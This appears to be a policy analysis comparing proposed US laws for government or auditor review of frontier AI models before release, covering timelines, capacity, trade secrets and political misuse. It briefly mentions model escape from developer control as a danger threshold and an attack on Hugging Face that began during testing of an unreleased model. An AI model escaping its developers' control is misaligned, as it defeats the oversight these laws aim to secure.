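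The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, relies on private auditors licensed by the government. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Sexton points out that nobody would have to decide before each release whether the model was safe enough, so a release would go ahead unless someone raised an alarm.

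Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers, and would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

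| Proposal | Reviewer | When the review takes place | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before first release and after substantial modifications, for 30 to 60 days | NSA recommendations not yet carried out, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Warner's bill | NSA | From at least 21 days before release | Nothing, though withholding access brings fines |
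| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Periodically | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Regularly | Order from a federal judge |

Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar the deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power until the Department of Energy has tested them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

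Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, spent September negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The model would presumably stay off the market while the company made its case, unless a judge ruled otherwise. Anthropic's draft also involves a judge, but the government would have to go to court, and the model would stay available in the meantime. With good evidence and a fast judge, the difference between the plans might be a few days. If the evidence were uncertain, as it usually is for a new danger, whoever had to prove the case would probably lose.

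Some bills would leave out models that a company has not released. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but it covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do cover internal use.

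None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill was before two House committees. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. By November, Cruz was hoping for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

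Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto their bills. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. One dispute, which could decide whether Illinois's audits ever begin, is whether a federal law should replace state ones. As introduced, the act would bar states from imposing new obligations on outside audits. Trahan's new outline would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law.

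### Thirty days out of every 42

Suppose that a developer releases a new version every six weeks, or 42 days, and that each one needs a 30-day review. The developer would have a version under review for 30 of every 42 days, or 71% of the time. If every review took the full 60 days, the next version would be ready before the review of the last one had finished. The burden falls sharply if only some releases count as substantial modifications:

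| Releases that need review | 30-day reviews | 60-day reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 71% of the time | All the time, with 1.4 versions under review on average |
| One in two | 36% | 71% |
| One in four | 18% | 36% |

China's review would fit this schedule even less well. If every version needed a filing that took three to six months, the developer would have two to four versions waiting at once.

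These figures overstate the loss in one respect, because engineers can work on the next version while they wait. The developer could still release every six weeks, but each version would reach customers a month late. That delay matters little for a slightly better writing assistant, but it is more serious for an update that fixes a dangerous flaw, because customers would keep using the flawed version for another month. England's building regulator had the same problem when it was slow to approve the replacement of unsafe cladding. A review law therefore needs a quick route for safety fixes, with a full check afterwards.

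The definition of a substantial modification matters far more under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill than under a law that requires only a report. Having to report an unimportant update means writing an unnecessary document, while having to submit it to the NSA may delay the update by a month.

The simplest test for whether a release needs review is how much computing power the developer used in training. An official can check the figure against a fixed limit without knowing much about the model. But a developer can make an existing model more dangerous with very little extra training, for example by letting it run commands on other computers or work unsupervised for days. A test based only on computing power would miss these changes and might require a review of a large retraining that made the model no riskier.

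Warner's bill instead defines a frontier model by what it can do. It covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). This definition is closer to the real concern, but a developer has to test a model to find out whether it must submit the model for testing. The developer's own staff would make the first judgement, and Boeing's handling of MCAS shows how a company can underrate a change that would be expensive to report.

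Regulators could combine the two approaches. A new training run above a certain size would always need a review. An update would also need one if it gave the model new permissions, or if it raised the model's score on agreed danger tests by more than a set amount above the last version the government had reviewed. Other updates could go ahead under a pre-approved change plan. The developer would still run the tests, but it would have less room to decide which results mattered.

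### Capacity and secrecy

If five developers each released a version every six weeks and every version counted, the government would have to do about 43 reviews a year. CAISI took about two years to complete roughly 40 evaluations. Its budget is $15 million, according to Sexton, which would allow about $350,000 per review if it spent everything on them. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would allow about $2.3 million per review. Reviewing only one release in four would have a similar effect without a larger budget.

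A shortage of reviewers delays tall buildings in England, but under the American AI Security Act it would allow developers to release models before their reviews were finished. If the NSA could complete only 30 of the 43 reviews on time, developers could release the other 13 models anyway. Developers might gain by answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the rules paused the deadline while the agency waited for an answer. Allowing release after the deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but the review protects the public only if the agency has enough staff. The government could at least publish a list of the models it had not finished reviewing.

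Developers would pay private auditors, so the number of auditors could grow with the industry. Sexton warns that being paid by developers could also turn auditors into rubber stamps. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether the private auditors were still independent. These reports could reveal a pattern of lenient audits, though probably only after several models had passed them.

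According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. An NSA analyst may know from classified intelligence which weaknesses a foreign government is trying to exploit, and can test whether a model makes them easier to exploit, while a private evaluator may have to guess which weaknesses to test. But few people outside the agency could judge whether a secret test justified refusing a release.

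Warner's bill would also make the government responsible for guarding trade secrets, because developers would have to hand over their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying for the training. An agency holding the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for spies. Officials could reduce this danger by testing the models on the developers' own computers, but they would then have to rely on each company to provide the right version.

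The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act lets developers redact public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Almost any detailed account of a dangerous capability could fit one of these categories. Redactions are easier to defend if a reviewer has seen the full text and can say whether they hide anything important.

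### Competition and political misuse

Trump opposes rules that could slow an industry he considers vital to competition with other countries, according to the Associated Press. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data. A month's delay could hurt a developer commercially if a rival released a similar model first, but all the leading developers within the United States would face the same wait.

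Chinese developers already wait longer for approval than the American AI Security Act would allow, which weakens the argument about foreign competition. It does not refute the argument, because China's assessment applies only to services for the public in China and deals partly with political speech. A Chinese company could offer a model abroad without waiting for the assessment, while American developers would have to go through a review before serving their main market.

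The fixed cost of preparing for a review could hurt small companies more than large ones. To avoid this, Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt start-ups, but also a small company with one unusually dangerous model.

Supporters of compulsory review reply that companies should not write the rules for their own products. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. OpenAI's limits on its assessors' contacts with staff support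 this argument.

Political misuse is the most serious objection to letting officials refuse a release. A president could delay a release from a company that had criticised him and speed up one from a company run by an ally. Sexton raises this possibility with Fable 5, because the Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had faced no similar order. He bases his claim that the two models had similar capabilities on a comparison of how well they write code, which is weak evidence that they were equally risky. But without a published reason for the order, nobody outside the government could rule out favouritism.

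An administration can also influence a review through appointments. According to The Next Web, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. An administration can reasonably worry about a reviewer's former employer, but if it excludes everyone who has worked at a leading developer, it will struggle to find people who understand the models.

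Sexton argues that Washington already has a veto and should follow set rules when using it. A law could require the government to apply the same tests to every developer, explain any refusal and review that refusal after a fixed time. Moving the review to private auditors would do less to limit political influence, because under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, still decides whether to issue an emergency order.

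Anthropic's draft offers more protection because a judge would have to agree and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after what happened to Fable 5. But the draft also sets a high threshold for action. Officials would have to show in advance that a model could cause a disaster on a scale that no incident disclosed by a leading developer had reached, according to Baker Botts.
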